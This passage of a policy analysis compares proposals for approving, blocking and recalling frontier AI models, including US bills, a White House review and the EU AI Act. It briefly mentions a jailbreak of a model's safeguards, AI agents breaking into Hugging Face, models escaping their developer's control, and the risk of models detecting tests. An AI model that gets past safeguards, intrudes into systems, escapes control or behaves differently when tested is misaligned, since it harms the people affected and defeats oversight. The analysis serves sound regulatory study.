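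The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *Review* (2025), from Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security legislation, notes that the bill provides no new money. It still calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, because of the penalty for withholding information, and predicts that it will develop into active regulation. The bill leaves room for this, since the department would have to recommend licensing requirements to Congress and develop options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

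### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe the act, developers could not release an advanced model without approval, a requirement the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not include. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the approval system, and independent verification organisations would do the testing.

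Developers could not release a model without approval, whatever the tests had found. Hashim and colleagues do not report the bill's compute threshold, the standard a model must meet, the penalties or the start date. The standard matters most, because without it readers cannot tell whether the regulator would refuse many models or hardly any.

Another open question is how much weight the regulator would have to give the verifiers' findings. If it had to approve any model with a favourable report, the verifier would effectively make the decision, and Calder would look for a friendly one. If the regulator could disagree, it would need enough experts of its own to know when to do so.

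Schiff (2026) had explained his reasons three months earlier in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, arguing that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and should not repeat the mistake. He considered placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. That idea is closer to the rival House proposal than to private verifiers who visit from outside.

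### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. The full text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service's *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text* (2026). Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three major congressional proposals with support from both parties.

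The draft covers frontier models, though Hashim and colleagues do not report how it defines them. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. In the Heron example, they would test the model before Calder's engineers began using it for everyday work. The other bills either leave models unchecked before internal use or rely on private verifiers to check them.

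It would be unlawful to release a model that failed the government's safety standards, or one that the Secretary of Commerce had blocked because it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues do not describe a general requirement for approval before release, and they use the term "licensing regime" only for MONITOR. In practice, the rules may differ little from an approval requirement, because a company with many government evaluators on site is unlikely to release a model before they have finished.

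The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the proposal would impose civil penalties for violations, and Jacobs describes it as a minimum standard that states could build on. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

CAISI would also gain the power to make companies set and keep to limits, well before release, on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Testing a finished model could not prevent such research, because it would already have been done.

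The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the proposal's other measures would not start for 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, most of its requirements would begin in September 2028. Until then, the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, but it would not have the bill's standards or evaluators to help it recognise such a danger. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about six months of 2026, so several generations of models could come out before the requirements began.

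The 18 months may still be optimistic, because a US agency normally has to propose a rule, invite comments and respond to them before it can enforce a standard. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
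|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Advanced models, threshold not reported | Frontier models, threshold not reported |
| Tester | Department of Energy | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Standard | None | Not reported | Set by the government |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody, if the developer takes part | New Commerce Department regulator | Secretary of Commerce |
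| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Not reported | Civil penalties, amounts not reported |
| Start | Programme within 90 days | Not reported | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months |
| Release barred for not taking part | Yes | Yes, since approval depends on review | Probably |
| Release barred for failing | No | Yes, if the regulator refuses approval | Yes |
| Release barred for lacking approval | No | Yes | Apparently not |

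The third major proposal, the FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standard and no general requirement of approval.

### The White House review

While Congress drafted bills, the White House set up its own review through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and focuses mainly on hacking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

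The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, the same agencies would set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They would also design a voluntary framework for developers.

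Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer may first ask the government whether an unreleased model qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government early access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. Those partners then receive it before the public so that they can protect critical infrastructure. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in its analysis *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a draft in May would have allowed 90 days, and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the limit covers only the period before the partners receive the model.

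On paper, a developer can decline all of this. The order rules out any reading that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It sets no pass mark for release and no penalty for a company that doesn't take part. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the same section builds the "scaffolding" for a compulsory regime, because the government will have a benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The benchmark covers only hacking, so Heron could be very good at helping novices make a pathogen and still stay below the threshold.

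Officials finished the framework on 1 August, 60 days after the order. Two days later, a White House official confirmed this in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but gave no details of the contents. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. It was still not public by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, reported that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

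### Why Conner calls it licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, calls the system "de facto licensing" in the title of his Lawfare article. He had made the argument in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together amount to one.

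For Conner, the decisive step came on 12 June, ten days after the order, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but it ended access for everyone, perhaps because Anthropic could not quickly check each user's nationality. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In Conner's view, OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and understood the threat. By then the government was in effect deciding what standard a model must meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it, without explicit authority from Congress.

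Other analysts reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto involuntary licensing or preapproval system and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A Just Security article put more weight on what the companies gain. It noted that firms often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest, and predicted that the order would give industry and the White House together more power.

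The case for the word "licensing" rests on how two companies were treated over about four weeks in the summer, before the framework existed. Their treatment shows that the government can hold up a release, but not that every frontier release now needs permission. A company that refused a request would break no licensing law, though it might face export controls the next day. Later evidence favours Conner, however. In December, Hashim and colleagues still described approval before release as the administration's current approach. They also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which does not sound voluntary.

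### Whether the government has delayed or refused a release

It has delayed at least one release and withdrawn at least one model from the public.

| Model | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Applied export controls on 12 June, after release | The public lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Applied the same controls | Commerce cleared it on 26 June for a small group of approved organisations |
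| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI for a limited launch on 26 June | The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July |

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, so the government's request delayed general access by about 12 days. According to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*, the company agreed to the request as the best route to wider access, but said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

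There is no public record of a final refusal. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so the June controls did not end that line of models. But a company that was refused privately might rename the model, retrain it or keep it for internal use, and outsiders would never learn of the refusal.

There is also no sign that a failed test caused either intervention. The classified benchmark was not due until August, and the government has published no score for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. The White House review affects release dates as an approval regime would, but a company cannot look up the test result its model would have needed for release.

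### Agency capacity

Critics of approval regimes doubt that any agency could review every frontier model well and on time. The queue example suggests they are right to worry. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no new funding. An earlier House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If a full review cost $5 million, that would pay for 20 reviews a year, provided CAISI spent the money on nothing else. Staffing may be a tighter limit than money, because people who can draw out a model's hidden abilities can usually earn far more at the companies that build the models.

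Supporters reply that legislators can charge developers for the cost of supervision, as New York's amended law does. They also argue that a quick screening test can clear most models in days, leaving only a few for full review. MONITOR would move much of the labour to private verifiers. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators could start work during development, leaving less to review between the end of training and release.

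These measures would probably make an approval regime workable for a handful of companies with a few major models each, but they would not be enough if the regime required a full review of every update. Congress would also have to fund the agency before companies were required to seek approval, because a backlog from the first year would delay later applicants too.

### Secrecy

A different complaint about the White House review is that only a small circle of people knows the rules. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Unless it does, companies cannot design models to meet the standard or argue that officials misapplied it, and the public cannot tell whether officials reviewed a model carefully or approved it as a favour. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure whenever an administration restricts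 a model, guarantee access to the courts, and perhaps give itself the power to overturn the restriction.

There is good reason to keep the test questions classified, because a company that knows them can train its model on them, and attackers might learn something from a detailed hacking benchmark. But these risks don't justify hiding which models the framework covers, how long a review may take, who decides, or how to challenge the result. Similarly, people taking a driving test know the rules and the pass mark but not the route.

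### The advantage to large companies

An approval regime can also protect the companies that already lead the market. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed its framework to selected technology firms and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The large firms could therefore prepare for the rules before their rivals had seen them.

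Even a public regime would burden small companies more than large ones. If a review cost the applicant $5 million, Calder would pay about 0.6% of its $800 million revenue, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would pay 25%. A review lasting several months would also hurt the start-up more, because Calder could keep selling its older models while the start-up might have nothing else to sell.

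Publishing the rules would remove the first advantage at almost no cost, but the second is harder to remove. Fees that rise with revenue would make a review more affordable for start-ups, and a guaranteed decision date would help them plan around the delay. Exempting small companies altogether would spare them both burdens, but a company with little revenue can still release a dangerous model. A better exemption would depend on the screening test, so that small companies with unremarkable models skip the full review but a model like Heron still goes through it.

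## Orders that block or withdraw a model

A start-up that cannot afford the fees of an approval regime, or wait out its delays, would do better under blocking orders, which let anyone release a model until an authority stops it. But the authority then has to notice the danger, prove it and act, perhaps while millions of people are already using the model.

### From warning sign to lifting

A block can involve five steps: a warning sign, a finding, an order, a court review and the lifting of the order. The US government took several of these steps in June 2026, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but no AI statute specified what the government had to prove.

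A developer has no application in which to report a worrying test result, so the warning has to come from elsewhere. In June it came from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), their method let the model identify software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls on Fable 5 therefore followed a failed test of safeguards, but the test was private and had no official pass mark.

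Governments can't count on such reports. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. This would also cover unreleased models, which employees could misuse or adversaries could steal.

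Next, the authority has to find that the danger is of the kind the statute names. Heron's estimated 1-in-100 chance per year of enabling a deadly attack would exceed a limit of 1 in 1,000. But if the law requires an "imminent" risk, the same estimate would probably not justify an order, because it implies a 99% chance that no such attack happens within a year.

An agency that can issue an order on its own authority may need only a day to do so. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Anthropic said it had to shut out Americans too because it could not check nationality in real time.

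Who has to prove what depends largely on whether a court becomes involved before or after the order. If the agency acts first, the company has to sue. To suspend the order during the case, an American company normally has to show that it will probably win and that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. If the agency needs a judge's permission, it has to make its case first, and the model stays available in the meantime.

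Finally, the law needs a way to end the block. If an order expires unless renewed, the government has to keep proving the danger, whereas an order that lasts until lifted requires the developer to prove that the repair works. Calder could do this fairly quickly for a simple fault, since 300 failed attacks on a new filter would meet a 1% limit. No statute specified what Anthropic had to show to get the June controls lifted.

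### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act includes both a duty to test models and a power to withdraw them. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society from especially powerful capabilities. These include models above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller ones.

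Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and tampering

The duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act sets no pass threshold for the risk that may remain after mitigation.

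A voluntary Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer must write down in advance how it will decide what is acceptable, using measurable tiers and a safety margin.

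A developer that signs the chapter may develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take measures such as adding safeguards and reassessing the model, or restricting, withholding or recalling it. This is a deployment prohibition based on self-assessment.

Suppose Calder signs the Code and its criteria allow expert attackers to succeed at most 1% of the time. If they succeed 4% of the time, Calder has to hold Heron back. If its criteria had allowed 5%, it could have gone ahead. The Code limits a company's freedom to set its own criteria by requiring it to justify them and to send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, still has the duties in Article 55 but must show in some other way that it meets them.

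### What the Commission can order

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, with access to its source code if necessary. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can evaluate a model before release. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

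The Act requires more evidence for an order to mitigate a risk than for an order to withdraw a model. The Commission may require a developer to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". But EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a milder measure such as a new filter.

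The Commission does not have to show that harm is imminent or get a judge's permission. It normally has to hear the developer first, and it can close a case by making the developer's promises binding. The developer can challenge a measure in the EU's General Court, but the measure stays in force unless the court suspends it. EU judges usually check the Commission's technical assessments for clear errors rather than redo them, so a developer with an equally plausible reading of the evidence could still lose.

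A developer that ignores a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that expected to earn more than the fine from a blocked model might prefer to pay, although the Commission could presumably fine it again if it continued to disobey.

So far the Commission has used the milder powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. It had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No restriction or recall appears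 to have followed by early December.

The Commission may also struggle to build a case. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to investigate a few suspicious models, since a blocking regime doesn't require officials to review every release, but it leaves little capacity to look for dangers nobody has reported. A recall would cover only the EU market, so someone elsewhere could still use Heron to make a pathogen that spread to Europe.

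The Act uses the opposite default for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting them on the market. For many systems, the maker performs this check itself. The Act bars the sale of an unassessed hiring tool but lets a developer release a far more capable general-purpose model without a regulator's approval. The requirements for high-risk systems have been delayed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as 高 reports.

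### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a policy framework that would let governments block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The framework covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

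In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and its power to block models was much narrower. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk.

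Commerce would have to petition a federal court for the order and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. That would be a marked change from the usual, more deferential review. If the government's laboratory measured a gain of 14 points from Heron, and Calder measured a gain of three, a judge would have to decide afresh which result to accept.

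The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell courts to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Courts deciding on an ordinary injunction consider the harm on both sides. Listing only the harms of a block would give Calder a stronger argument in a close case, though judges would probably consider the harm of leaving the model available anyway, since they could not issue an order without finding a serious risk.

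Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law. The draft would bar other agencies and officials from suspending a model, and Hashim reports that its wording would also stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. States would lose powers over AI safety, but Commerce could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, replied that a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time".

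Other critics focused on the evidence Commerce would have. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI predicted they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. If that evaluator missed a danger, Commerce would have little evidence to take to court.

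Hashim does credit the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act, including in its rules on company security and its treatment of models that escape containment.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text translated the company's proposals for a few congressional offices and did not include everything it wanted. He said the company wanted courts to be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers, while guarding against abuse of a substantial power. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when needed. He also said the draft would not replace export controls, so it might not have prevented the measures of June 2026.

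Cimino promised to revise the wording on state law and said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, which Anthropic had taken from California. He defended a "meaningful standard" for courts but did not promise to change the rule on deference. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called the wording on state law too broad. He said he had not read the text because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026).

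Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplace safety. He argues that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He says even workplace law is closer to his position than to Anthropic's, because an American court can issue a temporary order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. This suggests that the draft's standard of proof is a bigger weakness than its requirement for a judge. A judge can act within hours if the government has to make a plausible showing of serious danger, but could hardly do so if it must first prove every element of a catastrophe without deference to its experts.

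### The Senate talks and the House "kill switch" bill

Senate negotiators were working on another version of this power in September 2026. Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

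Under that arrangement, the court would become involved only after the government had made its decision, unlike in Anthropic's draft. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify models, while Cruz described the subject as catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Nobody had published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether a block would require a failed test or stay in force during a challenge.

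In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit its model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Developers of the most powerful models would have to build a "kill switch" to shut them down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

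Roll Call reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. At the higher rate, Calder's penalties would equal its annual revenue of $800 million in 40 days. Only weeks earlier, a shutdown requirement had seemed to have little chance of becoming law. A CSIS analysis through June 2026 found that SB 1047's shutdown requirement had been among that bill's most controversial provisions and that none of the newer state bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one. Lieu and Moran introduced their shutdown requirement days after the news of the Hugging Face incident.

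| | Who issues the order | What the government must show | Role of the courts | Penalty for disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Review afterwards, if the developer sues | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage | Decide before any block | Not reported |
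| Senate talks | Not settled | The model is unsafe, by a standard not yet published | Review if the company challenges | Not reported |
| House bill | Department of Homeland Security | An emergency of a kind that the rules cover | Not reported | Up to $20 million a day |

The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders and the FRONTIER Act's blocking power would also let the Secretary of Commerce act without going to court first.

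### Heron under an agency order and a court order

Suppose Calder has been selling Heron as a service for four months. A university researcher finds a way of phrasing questions that gets past the filter in 60% of attempts, and tells Calder and the government. Calder expects a better filter to take three weeks to build. A government laboratory reproduces the attack by day 2.

If an agency can issue the order, its head signs one on day 3, and Calder switches Heron off that afternoon. Calder asks for a hearing, where officials show that the laboratory reproduced the attack, and the order stays in force. On day 21 Calder finishes the new filter. Testers then make 300 varied attacks without success, and the agency lifts the order on day 24. Heron is available with the flaw for three days and off the market for three weeks.

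Under a law like Anthropic's draft, government lawyers spend ten days collecting evidence that an attack with a biological weapon is imminent and could seriously harm more than 50 people. They file their petition on day 12, and the judge hears both sides on day 26. By then Calder has replaced the filter, so the judge finds no imminent risk and refuses the order. Heron stays on the market throughout, and users can exploit the flaw for 21 days.

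Suppose Heron is as dangerous as the laboratory fears, and each day with the flaw brings a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack. The chance of at least one attack is then about 0.3% over three days and 2.1% over 21 days. If the laboratory is wrong, the agency has taken away a useful product for three weeks without making anyone safer.

The better procedure depends on the probability *q* that the laboratory is right, the expected harm per day *D* if it is right, and the loss per day *L* from switching Heron off. Blocking first is better during the dispute if *qD* > *L*, or equivalently if *q* > *L*/*D*. If an attack would cost $10 billion, *D* is $10 million a day. If customers and Calder together lose $1 million a day, the government should block first whenever *q* exceeds 10%.

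A court that required proof that the danger was more likely than not would refuse an order at any probability up to 50%. In this example, the court would wrongly leave Heron available whenever the probability was between 10% and 50%. The length of the case does not change the 10% figure, because the harm and the loss both grow each day, but a longer case does more damage if the court wrongly leaves the model available or wrongly withdraws it.

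The law can also combine the two procedures. A judge might grant a temporary order on day 4 based only on the laboratory's report, then hold a full hearing within two weeks. Heron would be exposed only one day longer than under the agency's order, and someone outside the agency would have checked the evidence. This works only if the temporary order requires less proof than the final one.

### Why published weights cannot be withdrawn

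All these procedures depend on Calder being able to switch Heron off, which it can't do if it has published the weights. Suppose Heron has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, so the file is about one terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a full copy takes a little over two hours to download. Even the agency's order on day 3 would come long after people had downloaded the first copies.

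EU product law distinguishes between withdrawal, which stops further supply, and recall, which aims to get back or disable what people already have. A company that runs a model as a service can do both by switching off the computers. With open weights, Calder could take down its own download page, but it could not find or disable the copies people had already downloaded. If 5,000 people had downloaded Heron and each had a 99% chance of obeying a request to delete it, about 50 copies would probably remain, and anyone who kept one could upload it again.

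An order might still deter casual users, because large hosting sites would probably remove the file and cloud companies would stop offering Heron. But a person who wanted the model for an attack could run a private copy, and neither a fine on Calder nor a kill switch on Calder's computers would affect that copy.

For open weights, the government therefore has to act before publication. The AI Act gives it a chance to do so. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the conditions for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. A legislator who preferred blocking orders for services could add a similar rule for weights, such as 60 days' notice before publication. The laboratory could then test Heron, and a court could hear the case, while Calder still held the only copy.

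## Performance standards, outside audits and liability

Approval regimes and blocking orders both rely on officials to judge individual models. Legislators who doubt that officials can do this well can use performance standards, outside audits or liability instead.

### What a rule can regulate

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer sort rules by which stage of a company's work they control. A design rule prescribes the equipment or technique a company must use. A performance rule sets only the result the company must achieve. A management rule requires the company to study its own hazards and to write and follow procedures for dealing with them.

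The House bill that would require developers to build a kill switch prescribes a design. China's standard sets an outcome by requiring a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. California's duty to write and follow a safety framework is a management rule, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus on such rules.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that design rules work best when companies are alike and the regulator knows which technique works, and performance rules when the regulator can measure results at a reasonable cost. Management rules suit industries that meet neither condition, which describes frontier AI quite well. They can have real effects. Lori Bennear (2007) found that factories in American states that required them to plan for pollution prevention cut their toxic releases by nearly 30% more than similar factories in other states, though the effect faded after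 about six years. Bennear could check whether the plans worked because factories report how many pounds of chemicals they release, but nobody has a similar count for catastrophic risk from AI.

### When missing a standard bars sale

How much a performance standard restrains a company depends on what happens when a product misses it. Suppose Heron misses the earlier 1% limit on successful attacks. If the law then bars its sale, the standard is a deployment prohibition, and Calder has to fix Heron before selling it. If the only penalty is a single $1 million fine, and Heron earns $30 million a year, Calder can pay the fine and keep selling Heron. A correction order might let Calder keep selling Heron while it builds a better filter, and a recall would come only after people had started using the model.

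US car safety law combines performance standards with a sales ban that relies on manufacturers to assess their own cars. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, nobody may sell a new car that misses a federal safety standard, but no official approves the car first. The manufacturer decides how to test it and certifies that it complies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later buys some cars and tests them itself. If a car misses a standard, or has a dangerous defect that no standard covers, the manufacturer must recall it by notifying owners and offering a free remedy.

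In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that a car's brakes comply with the law, but the Clean Air Act requires them to get an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before they may sell a new model.

### What AI lacks

Car regulators have an agreed way to measure safety. In one frontal crash test, engineers run a car into a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles an hour with a standard dummy in the front seat. They then calculate a head injury score:

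HIC = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × *ā*^2.5

Here *ā* is the average acceleration of the dummy's head between times *t*₁ and *t*₂, in multiples of gravity. The engineers use whichever interval of up to 15 milliseconds gives the highest score. The limit is 700 for a dummy the size of an average man. A steady 73 g for 15 milliseconds scores about 683 and passes, while 74 g scores about 707 and fails.

Making such tests precise enough for a court took years. The 1966 Act required standards to be stated in "objective terms", and in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972) a federal appeals court sent back an early crash-protection standard because the agency had not specified the test dummy well enough for different laboratories to get consistent results.

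Heron's trial with novices has no standard equivalent of the crash-test dummy. Its result depends on who volunteers, which problems they get and how long they have. An agency could standardise all of this, but the biology problems may become too easy within a year, while a dummy can stay useful for decades.

Cars are also more stable than Heron, which may change with every new filter or tool. Two cars of the same model and year behave much alike in a crash, and most owners don't alter the frame.

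Even a precise standard fails if the product can detect the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and fully run their pollution controls only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Prior approval did not prevent the fraud, since the cars had been certified. Researchers exposed it by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, which suggests that AI regulators should also examine how models behave in normal use.

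Recalls are tolerable for cars partly because each crash hurts few people, so regulators can learn from the first crashes before most of the harm happens. With Heron, the first attack might do most of the harm.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have tried to avoid writing a detailed performance standard into law. Their Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would have had private verifiers judge whether developers' safety practices were good enough. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

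On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's frontier AI provisions (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The table compares the bill with the draft, as summarised in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

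| | Draft, June 2026 | Bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must hire one | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency power to block a model | None | Secretary of Commerce |
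| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |

The July bill has three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A company that also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party to audit its compliance each year. Only companies in the top tier need a licensed verifier. Calder, which had $800 million in revenue last year, would probably fall outside that tier, no matter how dangerous Heron was.

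The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That is a serious weakness, given Kaplan's disclosure about training computation.

### The bill's pass mark

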